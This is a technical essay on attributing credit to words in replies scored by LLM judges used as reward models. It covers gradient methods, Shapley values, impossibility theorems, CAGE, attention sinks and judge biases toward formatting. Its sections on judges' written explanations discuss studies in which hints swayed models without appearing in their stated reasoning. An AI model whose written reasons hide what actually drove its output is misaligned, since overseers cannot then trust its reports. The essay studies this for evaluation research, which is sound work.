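Wu and colleagues have a plausible explanation. The end-of-turn token marks a finished response, and a reward model that judges reasoning is likely to react to that, so putting the token in place of a word adds information instead of removing it. Zeros and the average embedding carry no such signal, but both are artificial, and so far from normal input that the Taylor approximation may become less reliable. The padding token is a real token that almost never occurs inside a response. (It isn't perfectly neutral either, because in these models it also marks the end of a document.)

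However, the table reports accuracy after training, not faithfulness. A direct test would put each null token into the text, rerun the reward model and compare the change with the estimate. A null token might improve training for some other reason, such as spreading credit more evenly, and gaps of a point or two may partly be luck. The results also come from a reward model for mathematics, and a judge of medical replies may respond differently to the same tokens.

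A better null token cannot fully remove the ambiguity either, because a word's score depends on what replaces it. Suppose a lenient judge accepts advice to see any health professional. Replacing "doctor" with "nurse" then hardly changes the margin, but replacing it with "friend" changes it a great deal. Replacing it with a padding token breaks the grammar, which may cause part of the change. "Doctor" gets a different score in each case, and all three scores can be faithful to the judge.

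### Repeated and combined information

Suppose the fever reply gives the required advice twice, once as "If the fever lasts more than three days, see a doctor" and once as "Still feverish on day four? Book an appointment with your doctor." Either sentence alone satisfies the criterion. The judge's margin is 4 with one or both and −4 with neither.

Suppose another reply splits the advice across two sentences: "Three days is the longest you should wait at home with a fever. After that, see a doctor." Neither sentence is enough without the other, so the margin is 4 with both and −4 otherwise.

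To compare methods, let *a* and *b* be the strengths of the two sentences, from 0 when null tokens have replaced a sentence to 1 when it is fully present. The simplest formulas that fit these judges are

- *m* = −4 + 8(*a* + *b* − *ab*) when either sentence is enough, and
- *m* = −4 + 8*ab* when the judge needs both.

The slope with respect to *a* is 8(1 − *b*) in the first formula and 8*b* in the second. When both sentences are fully present, the slope is 0 for the repeated advice and 8 for the divided advice.

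Removing one sentence and running the judge again gives the same results. Removing one copy of the repeated advice doesn't change the margin, and removing half of the divided advice lowers it by 8. These scores are correct for single edits but are poor measures of credit. The repeated advice raised the margin by 8, yet both sentences score 0. In Grad2Reward, their words would get no more of the reward than filler words that also score 0. The divided advice also raised the margin by 8, but its two scores add up to 16.

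The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, was designed to divide a joint result fairly. It imagines adding the pieces of a text one at a time, records how much the margin changes when each piece arrives, and averages over all possible orders. For *n* pieces, the value of piece *i* is

*φ<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *m*(*S* with *i*) − *m*(*S*) ],

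where *S* runs over all selections of the other pieces, |*S*| is the number of pieces selected, and *m*(*S*) is the margin when null tokens replace everything outside *S*. With the repeated advice, a sentence raises the margin by 8 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, which averages to 4. With the divided advice it is the other way round, and the average is again 4.

| Score of each sentence | Gradient | Removing one sentence | Shapley value |
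|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated advice (either is enough) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Divided advice (the judge needs both) | 8 | 8 | 4 |

The Shapley values are the same for both replies and add up to 8 in each, as they should. But cutting a sentence would be safe in the first reply and would ruin the second, and an editor couldn't tell this from the Shapley values. When pieces of a text interact, one number per piece can't both divide credit fairly and predict the effects of edits.

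The gradient and the removal test agree in the table only because these formulas are linear in each sentence's strength when the other sentences are held fixed. Suppose instead that the margin for the divided advice rose to 4 when a sentence was at half strength, then stayed at 4 up to full strength. Removing the sentence would still lower the margin by 8, but the gradient at full strength would be 0, so a program using the gradient would miss a sentence that the verdict depended on. Pala and colleagues acknowledge that a first-order score such as GRAIL's doesn't account for tokens that become critical only in combination with others.

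Computing exact Shapley values takes one run of the judge for every possible selection of the text's parts. That is 8 runs for a reply of three sentences and 1,024 for ten. Two hundred tokens have about 10<sup>60</sup> selections, so word-level values have to be estimated from a sample. Most of those selections are also fragments unlike anything a judge normally reads, and the method needs a null token, as P2T does.

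Redundancy also makes scores unstable from one judge to another. One judge's verdict might depend only on "see a doctor", and an equally accurate judge's only on "book an appointment". *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that when features largely duplicate one another, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes only the Rashomon property, which means roughly that the features' order of importance can differ between equally good models. A ranking can still be correct for a single frozen judge, but it may be wrong for another, so it is weak evidence about which sentence made the reply good.

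### Missing and irrelevant words

When a reply fails because it lacks a warning, an attribution method may still attribute the failure to the words the reply does contain, and the scores it gives them can depend on something arbitrary.

Suppose a reply about a fever doesn't mention seeing a doctor and gets a margin of −4. The scores of a complete method, such as integrated gradients or Shapley values, must add up to the reply's margin minus the margin of the reference text. If the judge gives a reference row of null tokens a margin of −5, the scores add up to +1, so on balance the words appear to have *helped* a reply that failed. If the judge is less sure about the null tokens and gives them −1, the scores add up to −3, and words such as "rest" and "water" appear to have contributed to the failure. The reply and its margin are the same in both cases, and only the judge's margin for the artificial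 reference text differs.

Grad2Reward mostly avoids this problem by ignoring False verdicts, but the problem returns when a criterion is worded negatively. The judge prompt that Zhang and colleagues used includes the example "fails to give the user accurate information" and explains that such criteria carry negative points. Someone could easily write "fails to tell the user when to see a doctor", worth −5. The judge would correctly answer True for the incomplete reply, and softmax would divide the penalty among the reply's words, including its good advice about fluids.

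Training may still teach the model to add the missing advice, because an answer that includes it earns a higher total than the others in its group. The useful information then comes from the difference between the answers' totals, and the word scores in the incomplete answer add nothing.

Inserting the missing sentence and running the judge again measures an omission more directly. If the margin rises from −4 to 4, the omission had lowered it by 8. This method requires guessing what is missing, which is usually possible from the criterion.

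Words unrelated to the criterion can also receive scores. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews work on suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help a model correct for another input. For example, a judge might check whether a reply advises seeing a doctor by counting mentions of doctors and subtracting one for each quotation, because replies often quote a question that already mentions a doctor. Quotation marks would then have a negative score even if they were equally common in replies with and without the advice. According to the paper, plain gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give weight to such variables.

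In this case the score describes the judge correctly, but a model trained on that score might stop quoting the user without giving better advice.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

So far the examples have used particular judges. Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim asked what anyone could safely infer from attribution scores for every model in a broad class. Their theorems, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2024. The main one concerns methods with two properties:

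- A method is complete in the sense already described. If there are several references, their average output takes the place of the single one.
- A method is linear, in the sense used here, if it treats separate effects separately. When a model is a sum of functions that each depend on a single feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values.

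The theorem is about what the model does when a feature changes within some neighbourhood of the actual input. It assumes that at least one reference lies outside this neighbourhood, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine different behaviours inside the neighbourhood with compensating behaviour outside it. Neural networks easily satisfy the second condition.

Suppose someone uses only the scores to decide which of two behaviours the model has near the input. For each behaviour, the worst-case probability of a correct decision is the lowest probability over all models with that behaviour. By the theorem, these two worst-case probabilities add up to at most 1. A coin toss already reaches that limit, because it is right half the time in either case.

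An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the reference is at *x* = 0 and the actual text is at *x* = 2. One judge's margin equals *x*, so it rises from 0 to 2. Another judge's margin rises from 0 to 3 at *x* = 1, then falls to 2 at *x* = 2. Both margins end 2 higher than they began, so by completeness the score is 2 for both judges. But a small increase in *x* from its actual value would raise the first judge's margin and lower the second's, so the score doesn't show which way the margin would move.

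Gradient × embedding isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to Grad2Reward's scores. In the example, gradient × embedding is 2 × 1 = 2 for the first judge and 2 × (−1) = −2 for the second, and both signs are correct for a small change. But Grad2Reward is meant to estimate the effect of setting the feature to zero. The second score implies that this would raise the margin by 2, when it would lower it by 2. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* also includes results on the plain gradient, which is reliable only for very small changes, and swapping one word for another is usually not a small change.

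The theorem is a worst-case result. It guarantees that any given way of reading the scores will fail for some models, but it doesn't establish how common such models are, or whether a particular trained judge is one of them. Scores from integrated gradients might predict the effects of edits quite well for one judge and badly for another. The method's mathematical properties, such as completeness and linearity, are therefore not enough reason to trust the scores without checking them on the judge being used.

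Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, despite the theorem, repeated runs of the model can answer questions about its behaviour once they are stated precisely. For example, it takes two runs of the judge to find out whether replacing "doctor" with "nurse" lowers the margin by more than 1.

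## Judges that write out their reasoning before the verdict

The attributions described so far are for judges that answer True or False immediately. Many judges first write a sentence or two about why the reply meets or fails the criterion.

Zhang and colleagues use both kinds of judge. The one that supplies Grad2Reward's gradients must return only a verdict, and it normally has 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The one that grades the trained writer at the end has nearly the same prompt but must write an explanation before its verdict. It is also a larger model, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. The gradient scores therefore describe how the first judge reached its verdict, and a word that influenced that judge may have had little effect on the second.

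### Two paths to the verdict

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If the judge writes an explanation first, the reply being judged can affect the verdict directly, or it can affect the explanation, which then affects the verdict. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applies standard terms from causal statistics to these paths. The direct effect of changing the input is how much the outcome changes when the reasoning stays fixed. The indirect effect is the change that passes through the reasoning.

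Consider an invented judge for the fever reply. It writes "The reply mentions a doctor" if the reply contains the sentence about seeing one, and "The reply does not mention a doctor" otherwise. Its margin is

*m* = −6 + *a* + 2*b* + 7*c*,

where *a* is 1 if the reply contains the doctor sentence, *b* is 1 if it contains the paracetamol sentence, and *c* is 1 if the explanation reports a mention of a doctor. Otherwise each is 0. Mixing replies and explanations separates the two paths:

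| Reply | Explanation | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | "mentions a doctor" | 4 |
| Doctor sentence removed | "mentions a doctor" (kept from the first run) | 3 |
| Complete | "does not mention a doctor" (swapped in) | −3 |
| Doctor sentence removed | "does not mention a doctor" (newly written) | −4 |

The doctor sentence has a direct effect of 1, an indirect effect of 7 and a total effect of 8. (The two parts add up here because the margin is a plain sum. They needn't if the reply and the explanation interact.)

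With the explanation held fixed, the gradient of this verdict gives 1 to the doctor sentence, 2 to the paracetamol sentence and 7 to the judge's own explanation. The explanation can't receive a reward because the writer didn't produce it. If softmax at a temperature of 1 divided the reward between the reply's two sentences, the paracetamol sentence would get 73%, even though removing it lowers the margin by only 2.

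The gradient misses the second path because the explanation consists of discrete tokens. A tiny change to the embedding of "doctor" slightly changes the probabilities of the explanation's words, but not the words already written. The gradient includes some influence that passes through the network's internal numbers at the explanation's positions, but it doesn't include the effect of a different reply leading to a different explanation.

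The missing part has a formula. Let *p*(*c* | *x*) now be the probability that the judge writes explanation *c* for reply *x*. The average margin over all explanations is Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *p*(*c* | *x*) *m*(*x*, *c*), and its gradient is

Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *p*(*c* | *x*) ∂*m*(*x*, *c*)/∂*e<sub>t</sub>* + Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *p*(*c* | *x*) *m*(*x*, *c*) ∂log *p*(*c* | *x*)/∂*e<sub>t</sub>*.

An ordinary backward pass from the verdict estimates only the first sum. Sampling explanations could give an estimate of the second, but a noisy one. For example, if every explanation led to the same margin, the terms of the second sum would cancel on average, but a single sample would still give the reply's words meaningless scores.

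In real models, the balance between the two paths varies. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and studied cases where the written reasoning didn't mention the hint. They measured the direct effect by adding the hint but keeping the reasoning the model wrote without it. They measured the indirect effect by keeping the original question but swapping in the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint.

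With the professor hint, the swapped reasoning had a significant effect for all three small models on all three datasets. The direct effect was larger for Gemma-3-4B on two datasets, and the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on two, so no fixed correction could make up for the missing path. But the model that checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint found only 31% of the mentions, so some of the reasoning classified as not mentioning the hint probably did mention it.

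### Passing influence back through the explanation

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, proposed a remedy called CAGE. It starts with any ordinary attribution method and scores each generated token against everything before it, including the model's own earlier output. The program sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that each token's sources add up to 1. If *A* is the table of these shares, the total influence is

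*Y* = *A* + *A*<sup>2</sup> + *A*<sup>3</sup> + … = *A*(*I* − *A*)<sup>−1</sup>,

where *I* is the identity matrix. *A* contains direct influence, *A*<sup>2</sup> contains influence through one intermediate token, and so on. The series ends because a token can influence only later tokens.

For the invented judge, with each sentence as one unit, the verdict's shares are 0.1 for the doctor sentence, 0.2 for the paracetamol sentence and 0.7 for the explanation. The explanation depends entirely on the doctor sentence, so the doctor sentence's share becomes 0.1 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.8, and the paracetamol sentence's share stays at 0.2. These shares are in the same proportion as the total effects of 8 and 2.

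The match is exact because the invented judge fits CAGE's assumptions. These include that influence is linear, so shares multiply along a path, and that negative influence can be ignored. If the explanation also included "but it doesn't ask about other symptoms", and this lowered the margin, CAGE would discard the effect.

CAGE requires shares to add up to 1, and its table has no column for the judge's own habits, so it traces everything the judge writes to words in the prompt and the reply. If a judge began every explanation with "The reply is clear and helpful", whatever the reply said, CAGE would still trace that sentence entirely to those words. CAGE also can't separate the wording of an explanation from its meaning. A word in the reply that made the judge write "doctor" instead of "physician" would get credit even if either word would have led to the same verdict.

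Walker and Ewetz call CAGE an abstraction and don't present it as a description of the model's internal computation. They tested it on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion, using three datasets:

- Math contains short word problems with irrelevant sentences added.
- MorehopQA contains questions that require several facts.
- Facts asks the model to repeat some of the claims in a list.

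The experiments compared CAGE with the usual practice of adding up only the prompt's direct influence, for each of five attribution methods. The coverage test measures how many of a problem's relevant sentences get roughly an equal share of the attribution. The deletion tests remove highly scored sentences and track the probability of the original output.

| Test and data | Models | Comparisons won by CAGE | Average gain | Largest gain |
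|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, Math | All four | 17 of 20 | 40% | 134% |
| Deletion, Math | All four | 40 of 40 | 16% | 37% |
| Deletion, MorehopQA and Facts | Two 8B models | 40 of 40 | 11% | 30% |
| Deletion, MorehopQA and Facts | 3B and 4B models | 40 of 40 | 11% | 28% |

The 40% gain in the abstract comes from the coverage test, which is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness. An attribution scores well on it by selecting the sentences a person would need to solve the problem, whether or not the model used them. The deletion results are better evidence of faithfulness, and the gains there are consistent but smaller.

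The gains also depend on the starting method. With integrated gradients, the most similar of the five to gradient × embedding, coverage rose by 15% and 8% on two models and fell slightly on the other two. The largest gains came from methods that replace whole sentences.

Walker and Ewetz conclude that dropping the assumptions makes the results worse, but their figures are mixed. On MorehopQA with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, allowing shares that don't add up to 1 worsened the deletion score (lower is better) from 0.186 to 0.212 when the starting method replaced sentences. The score improved slightly, from 0.351 to 0.346, when the starting method combined attention with integrated gradients. Each figure comes from 100 examples, so the second difference may well be due to chance.

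None of these tests involved a judge. If a judge returns only a verdict, CAGE has no explanation to trace, so it adds essentially nothing to ordinary attribution. It would matter for a judge like the final grader that Zhang and colleagues used.

Work in other settings gives some support for tracing backwards. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces the output of AI agents through the earlier turns of a conversation. One-step attribution gave a score above zero to fewer than 20% of the true sources two steps back from the output, while step-by-step tracing did so for more than half.

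*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the chain. It runs the model once on the original prompt and once with the words of interest masked, keeping the written response fixed. It then divides the change in the log-probability of the whole response, including both reasoning and answer, among those words. The words' scores can be negative, and they add up to the measured change. On Qwen3-8B, *DeltaTrace* scored best on one deletion measure in 10 of 13 tasks, against six other methods that didn't include CAGE.

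For a judge, however, attribution over the whole response measures influence on the explanation as well as the verdict. The verdict may be one token out of 40, so a word in the judged reply that strongly affected the explanation's phrasing could score higher than the word that decided the verdict.

### Explanations that follow the verdict

An explanation can influence the verdict only if the judge writes it first. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) compared three prompts that ask a judge to choose between two summaries. The plain prompt asks for a verdict and a short explanation. The structured prompt adds four criteria, such as accuracy and fluency. Both prompts have an output format that puts the verdict before the explanation, although the paper describes structured prompting as reasoning before deciding. Only the third prompt, Proof-Before-Preference, clearly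 puts the evidence first. The judge writes notes with quotations, the program locks them, and the judge then scores the summaries from the notes alone.

The experiment kept the summaries fixed and changed their labels. The judge saw no labels, labels attributing the first summary to a language model and the second to older software, the same labels swapped, or uninformative badges. In another condition, the judge saw the swapped labels first and then the original ones.

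In the main comparison, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so the labels should have made no difference. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The table gives the range across five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each tested on 1,000 comparisons:

| Prompt | First summary chosen, no labels | First summary chosen, with labels | Ties, no labels | Ties, with labels |
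|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 46–55% | 75–100% | 0% | 0% |
| Structured | 10–21% | 66–92% | 71–84% | 8–22% |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 3–9% | 4–9% | 82–94% | 83–93% |

With the first two prompts, the labels changed many verdicts. When the original labels replaced the reversed ones, the judges changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases with the plain prompt and 5% to 22% with Proof-Before-Preference.

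When the labels were reversed, all five judges given the plain prompt still chose the first summary in 75% to 100% of cases. If they simply preferred whichever summary carried the language-model label, they should have switched to the second. Something other than the labels' meaning may have contributed to their choices.

The results on the explanations are harder to use. Tapwal and colleagues report that explanations changed by about 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the verdict stayed the same. By their formula, a change of 0.75 means the two explanations' embeddings point in largely opposite directions, which would be surprising for two texts about the same summaries. A second measure compared the explanations' language with descriptions of the labels. The explanations leaned towards the favoured label in about 43% of cases for Mistral-7B, but in 10% or fewer for three of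 the other judges. The paper reports no confidence intervals.

The study shows that labels can change verdicts, but it doesn't directly test whether the written reasons determined those verdicts. Tapwal and colleagues say that resistance to irrelevant labels is necessary for reliable explanations, but not sufficient. A direct test would swap the locked notes on the two summaries and check whether the scores switched too. Proof-Before-Preference may also owe much of its success to its many ties. These were correct for near-identical summaries, but a judge that must answer True or False can't declare a tie.

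### Weighing the explanation against the gradient

Unlike a score for each word, a written explanation can identify an omission, such as a missing warning, or reveal the rule that the judge applied. For example, the explanation "The reply mentions a doctor" suggests that the judge checked whether the reply mentioned a doctor, not whether it advised seeing one. A high score on "doctor" is consistent with either rule.

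But a judge's explanation can omit something that influenced the verdict. If a label in the prompt affects the verdict directly, a gradient may give that label a high score even though the explanation never mentions it. For a judge that explains first, a gradient from the verdict is therefore most useful for detecting influences that bypass the explanation, and is a poor guide to the reply's total effect.

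The written reasoning and the gradient can also both miss an influence. In Zaman and Srivastava's experiments, hints changed the reasoning without appearing in it. Reading that reasoning wouldn't reveal the hint, and a gradient that holds the reasoning fixed would miss the hint's effect on which words the model wrote. But a model that leaves the hint out of one explanation may still be able to report it. When they sampled 16 explanations per question from Gemma-3-4B, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor in the hint was close to 90%. With two less explicit kinds of hint, extra samples made little difference for the small models.

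Rerunning the judge can settle such cases, but only if it writes a new explanation each time. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) removes one sentence at a time and measures the change in the probability of each later sentence as originally written. This takes only about one run per sentence and shows which parts of a reply supported a particular explanation, but not what the judge would have written without them. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measures that by sampling 100 new continuations and comparing the final answers. Doing the same for the three-sentence fever reply would take 400 runs of the judge for a single criterion, with 100 for the original and 100 after each deletion.

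## Why scores gather on punctuation, formatting and the edges of a text

Attribution sometimes gives the highest scores to full stops, line breaks and the first few words of a reply. Some features of a language model's architecture raise the scores of these tokens whatever the text is about. But the judge may also have based its verdict on the layout, in which case the scores are accurate and the judge is at fault. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which of these happened.

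### Peaks at the start and the end

GRAIL, published in June 2026, scores each token of a mathematical solution by how strongly the writer's own final answer depends on it. Pala and colleagues scaled the reasoning in every solution to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the final weights at each position. The averages formed a U, with peaks in the first and last tenths. Logarithms and limits had already shrunk the few extreme scores to produce these weights, so the peaks in the raw scores were probably much steeper.

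Three groups of tokens also needed correction by hand:

- The marker that opens the final answer could score high because it stands next to the answer. Pala and colleagues gave it the neutral weight of 1, since they didn't want to reinforce formatting over reasoning.
- The tokens of the answer itself often scored low, so they received the maximum weight of 5.
- Tokens after the answer scored almost zero, because a later token can't affect an earlier one. They received a weight of 1, since a model that learned too little from them might become less certain about when to stop.

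Pala and colleagues explain the U-shaped scores by position. Every later token can draw on the opening ones, and the closing tokens come just before the answer, so both would score high regardless of their content. This is plausible, but solutions tend to begin by restating the problem and end by stating the result, so the words at the edges may also score high because of their content.

In the middle of the reasoning, wrong solutions had higher weights than correct ones. Pala and colleagues suggest that the extra weight marks the errors, but the scaling could also produce this difference. The program compares each token's log-score with the average for the whole solution, which includes the near-zero scores after the answer. More text after the answer lowers that average and raises the weights of everything before it. If wrong solutions tended to continue longer after their answer, their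 reasoning would get higher weights even if those weights had no link to the errors.

None of these figures measures Grad2Reward's scores, which come from a judge's verdict. The mechanism still applies, because the judge is the same kind of network and its scores come from a similar gradient.

### How the order of reading favours the edges

In each layer, the attention weights that a position assigns add up to 1. In most language models, attention is causal, meaning a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

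This alone is enough to favour some positions. Take "See a doctor." and a network that has learned nothing, so that each position attends equally to everything it can see. Let the network produce its output at the full stop. The table shows how much of the output comes from each token:

| Network | See | a | doctor | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two layers | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
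| Two layers, each keeping half of the old value | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

After one layer, every position already contains some of "See", and the second layer averages those mixtures. The share of "See" is therefore (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4, or 52%. Real networks also carry each position's old value past every layer through a residual connection, which helps the last position keep its own information. The bottom row includes this connection, and its shares are higher at the two ends than in the middle. "Doctor" contributes least because of its position, since this network's calculation doesn't use the meanings of the words.

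Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked out the general case. Without residual connections, the influence of a token at position *x*, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, after *H* layers is

*ρ*(*x*) = (ln 1/*x*)<sup>*H*−1</sup> / (*H* − 1)!,

which grows without limit towards the start. Residual connections add a spike at the very end. An untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model had the predicted U, with influence about 100 times greater at the peak than at the lowest point. In the trained version of the model, the ratio was about 1,000.

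Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measured the effect in ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They averaged the length of the gradient at each position across 1,000 web texts of 256 tokens, so the content of any one text made little difference. The profiles were broad and often U-shaped, with higher values at both ends. For five of the models, they also calculated a profile without using the text's content, from only the causal order, the models' fixed preference for nearby tokens, and how strongly each layer mixes positions. The calculated profiles differed from the measured ones by 0.02 to 0.15, on a scale where 1 means moving all the influence from one end of the text to the other.

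A gradient can poorly predict the effect of a large change, so Herasimchyk and colleagues also set each embedding to zero and measured how far the predicted token's logit moved. The profiles from the two methods differed by only 0.06 on average. So the peaks aren't just an error in the linear approximation, and a more accurate formula with the same reference point would probably show them too.

In a judge's prompt, however, the reply usually has instructions before and after it, so the edges of the reply aren't the edges of the prompt. Chowdhury argues that any stretch of text between two boundaries has its own smaller U. To test whether the model detects boundaries, he joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators. The trained Qwen2 model had spikes of influence at the joins, and the untrained one had none. This makes peaks at the edges of a judged reply likely, but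 the evidence comes from one half-billion-parameter model, and spikes at the joins are weaker evidence than a full U between them would be. GRAIL's results fit Chowdhury's argument, since its solutions follow a question and still have a peak at their start.

The high score of GRAIL's answer marker probably applies less well to a judge's verdict, because the tokens next to a verdict are usually part of the judge's own output format, which earns no reward.

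### Attention sinks

Punctuation can also score high in the middle of a text. Attention weights must add up to 1 even when none of the earlier tokens is useful, so models learn to put the surplus on a few tokens with little meaning. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named these tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. In one experiment, a Llama 2 model processed a book of 65,000 tokens while keeping only the latest 1,024 in memory. Its perplexity (lower means better prediction) was 5,158. When the model kept the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity fell to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so having tokens in those positions mattered much more than which tokens they were.

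The most common attention sink is the first token of the prompt. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this token often gets the most attention in 98% of attention heads, the units that each compute one set of attention weights. In a judge's prompt, it is normally part of the instructions. But *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) also found sinks later in texts, including full stops, colons and line breaks, which most replies contain.

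A sink can attract a lot of attention but pass on very little information. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) examined an attention head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. Its sink is the start-of-text token, and the list of numbers that token passes on had the smallest magnitude of any token's. Splitting a rating among tokens according to their attention weights, as Chan and colleagues do, could therefore reward tokens that pass on almost nothing.

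Gradient scores don't use attention weights directly, but they can also be large at a sink. For example, suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to a full stop, which passes on 0, and 10% to "doctor", which passes on 1. Its output is 0.1. The head computes these weights by applying a softmax to two raw attention scores. If the raw score of "doctor" rises slightly, the output rises at a rate of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the raw score of the full stop rises instead, the output falls at the same rate, because the full stop takes attention away from "doctor". GRAIL and P2T ignore the signs of these effects, so they could give the full stop nearly as high a score as "doctor".

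Without the full stop in this example, the output would rise from 0.1 to 1. But another mark that attracted the same attention would also keep it at 0.1. A score that compares the full stop with zeros may therefore measure how much the output depends on having some token in that position, rather than on that token being a full stop.

Some newer models have weaker sinks. Su and colleagues mention Qwen3-Next, which adds gates to its attention, and GPT-OSS, which has a learned term that absorbs surplus attention. Judges based on such models may give less weight to punctuation. The peaks at the edges would probably remain, since causal attention and residual connections are enough to produce them.

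### Judges that respond to presentation

A high score on formatting can also be accurate. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines scoring bias as a systematic difference in score between two inputs that differ only in surface features irrelevant to their meaning.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured such biases in five judges, using pairs of answers that deserved a tie. In 50 pairs, one answer used markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and the other gave the same content in plain prose. Soumik later added copies of these pairs with the answers in reverse order. In another 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the other.

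| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Readability alone doesn't explain how often most of the judges chose markdown, though the check covered only 30 pairs. Two people compared those pairs and preferred markdown in 57% on average, while four of the judges chose it in 73% to 97% and GPT-4o in 53%. On length, all five judges chose a complete answer over a cut-off version of it in at least 88% of cases, so they could detect missing content even if they also favoured padding.

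These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 kinds of bias and found that even strong judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several of them. Researchers have also found that some judges accept answers with no real content.

When a judge model chooses between two answers with the same content, it can choose by almost nothing except presentation. Presentation has less influence when the judge checks a criterion such as "tells the user to see a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days". If bullet points add 0.8 to the verdict margin, a reply with a margin of −0.3 without them goes from False to True, while a reply with a margin of 4 gets the same verdict either way. A modest bias would therefore change verdicts mainly in close cases, but it could affect the margin, and so the attribution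 scores, in every case.

Whether a token is superficial also depends on the criterion. If the criterion is "presents the steps as a numbered list", the judge should respond to the digits and line breaks.

### Four possible results of a replacement

Replacing a token and running the judge again helps to separate a misleading score from a biased judge. There are four possible results:

| | The verdict changes | The verdict stays the same |
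|---|---|---|
| High score | The judge relied on the token. If the token is superficial, the judge had a bad reason. | The score overstates the token's importance, or the replacement does the same job. |
| Low score | The score missed something that the judge relied on. | The token made no difference by itself, as the score suggested. |

For example, suppose the original fever reply gets a margin of 4 and its final full stop has the highest score. Replacing the full stop with a semicolon lowers the margin only to 3.9, so the margin evidently depends little on that token being a full stop. The high score may come from the token's position at the end of the reply or from its role as a sink, which a semicolon can also fill. In either case, the score is not a reason to reward the full stop.

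Now suppose another reply has three bullet points: "Rest", "Drink plenty of water" and "Get help if the fever goes on too long". It doesn't say how long to wait or mention a doctor, so the verdict should be False. The judge answers True with a margin of 0.5, and the bullets have the highest scores. When someone rewrites the list as plain sentences with the same words, the margin falls to −0.6 and the verdict becomes False. The attribution was right, and a better method would highlight the same bullets. The judge is what needs fixing. (It may be necessary to replace all the bullets at once, because two bullets may influence the judge as much as three.)

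The margin is more informative than the verdict in both examples. A drop in the margin from 4 to 1 would leave the verdict at True but show that the judge relied heavily on the token.

The replacement must also preserve the content, which is hard to ensure. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) is a useful example. It altered only spelling and punctuation, using rules that never add, remove or reorder content words, and had four judges choose which of two options each text supported. But it did not check every altered text for changes in meaning.

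### Filters and what they hide

The simplest remedy is a skip list, which excludes certain tokens from the scores. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) used one in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* when they compared the words behind a model's answer with the words behind its explanation. Their paper is inconsistent about punctuation. The main text gives it as an example of what they skipped, but an appendix says that they skipped only structural markers and kept punctuation because it may reflect how the model has learned to reason. That is a good reason to keep it, because skipping punctuation assumes that it never matters, which is one of the things attribution is supposed to test.

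A skip list can also make a bad verdict look reasonable. If bullets hold 90% of the reward, "doctor" 6% and all other words 4%, then removing the bullets and rescaling raises "doctor" to 60% on the heat map, even though the verdict still depended mostly on the bullets.

Filtering may also move the problem to other words. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) used average attention patterns to predict how a model's internal representation of each token changes from layer to layer. The largest errors were on boundary tokens, which also received 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention as content words. In a rerun without punctuation, spaces or line breaks, the errors were just as concentrated, but on words such as "but", "is" and "the". These are prediction errors, not attribution scores, so the result is only a parallel, but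 it suggests checking which tokens score highest after each filter.

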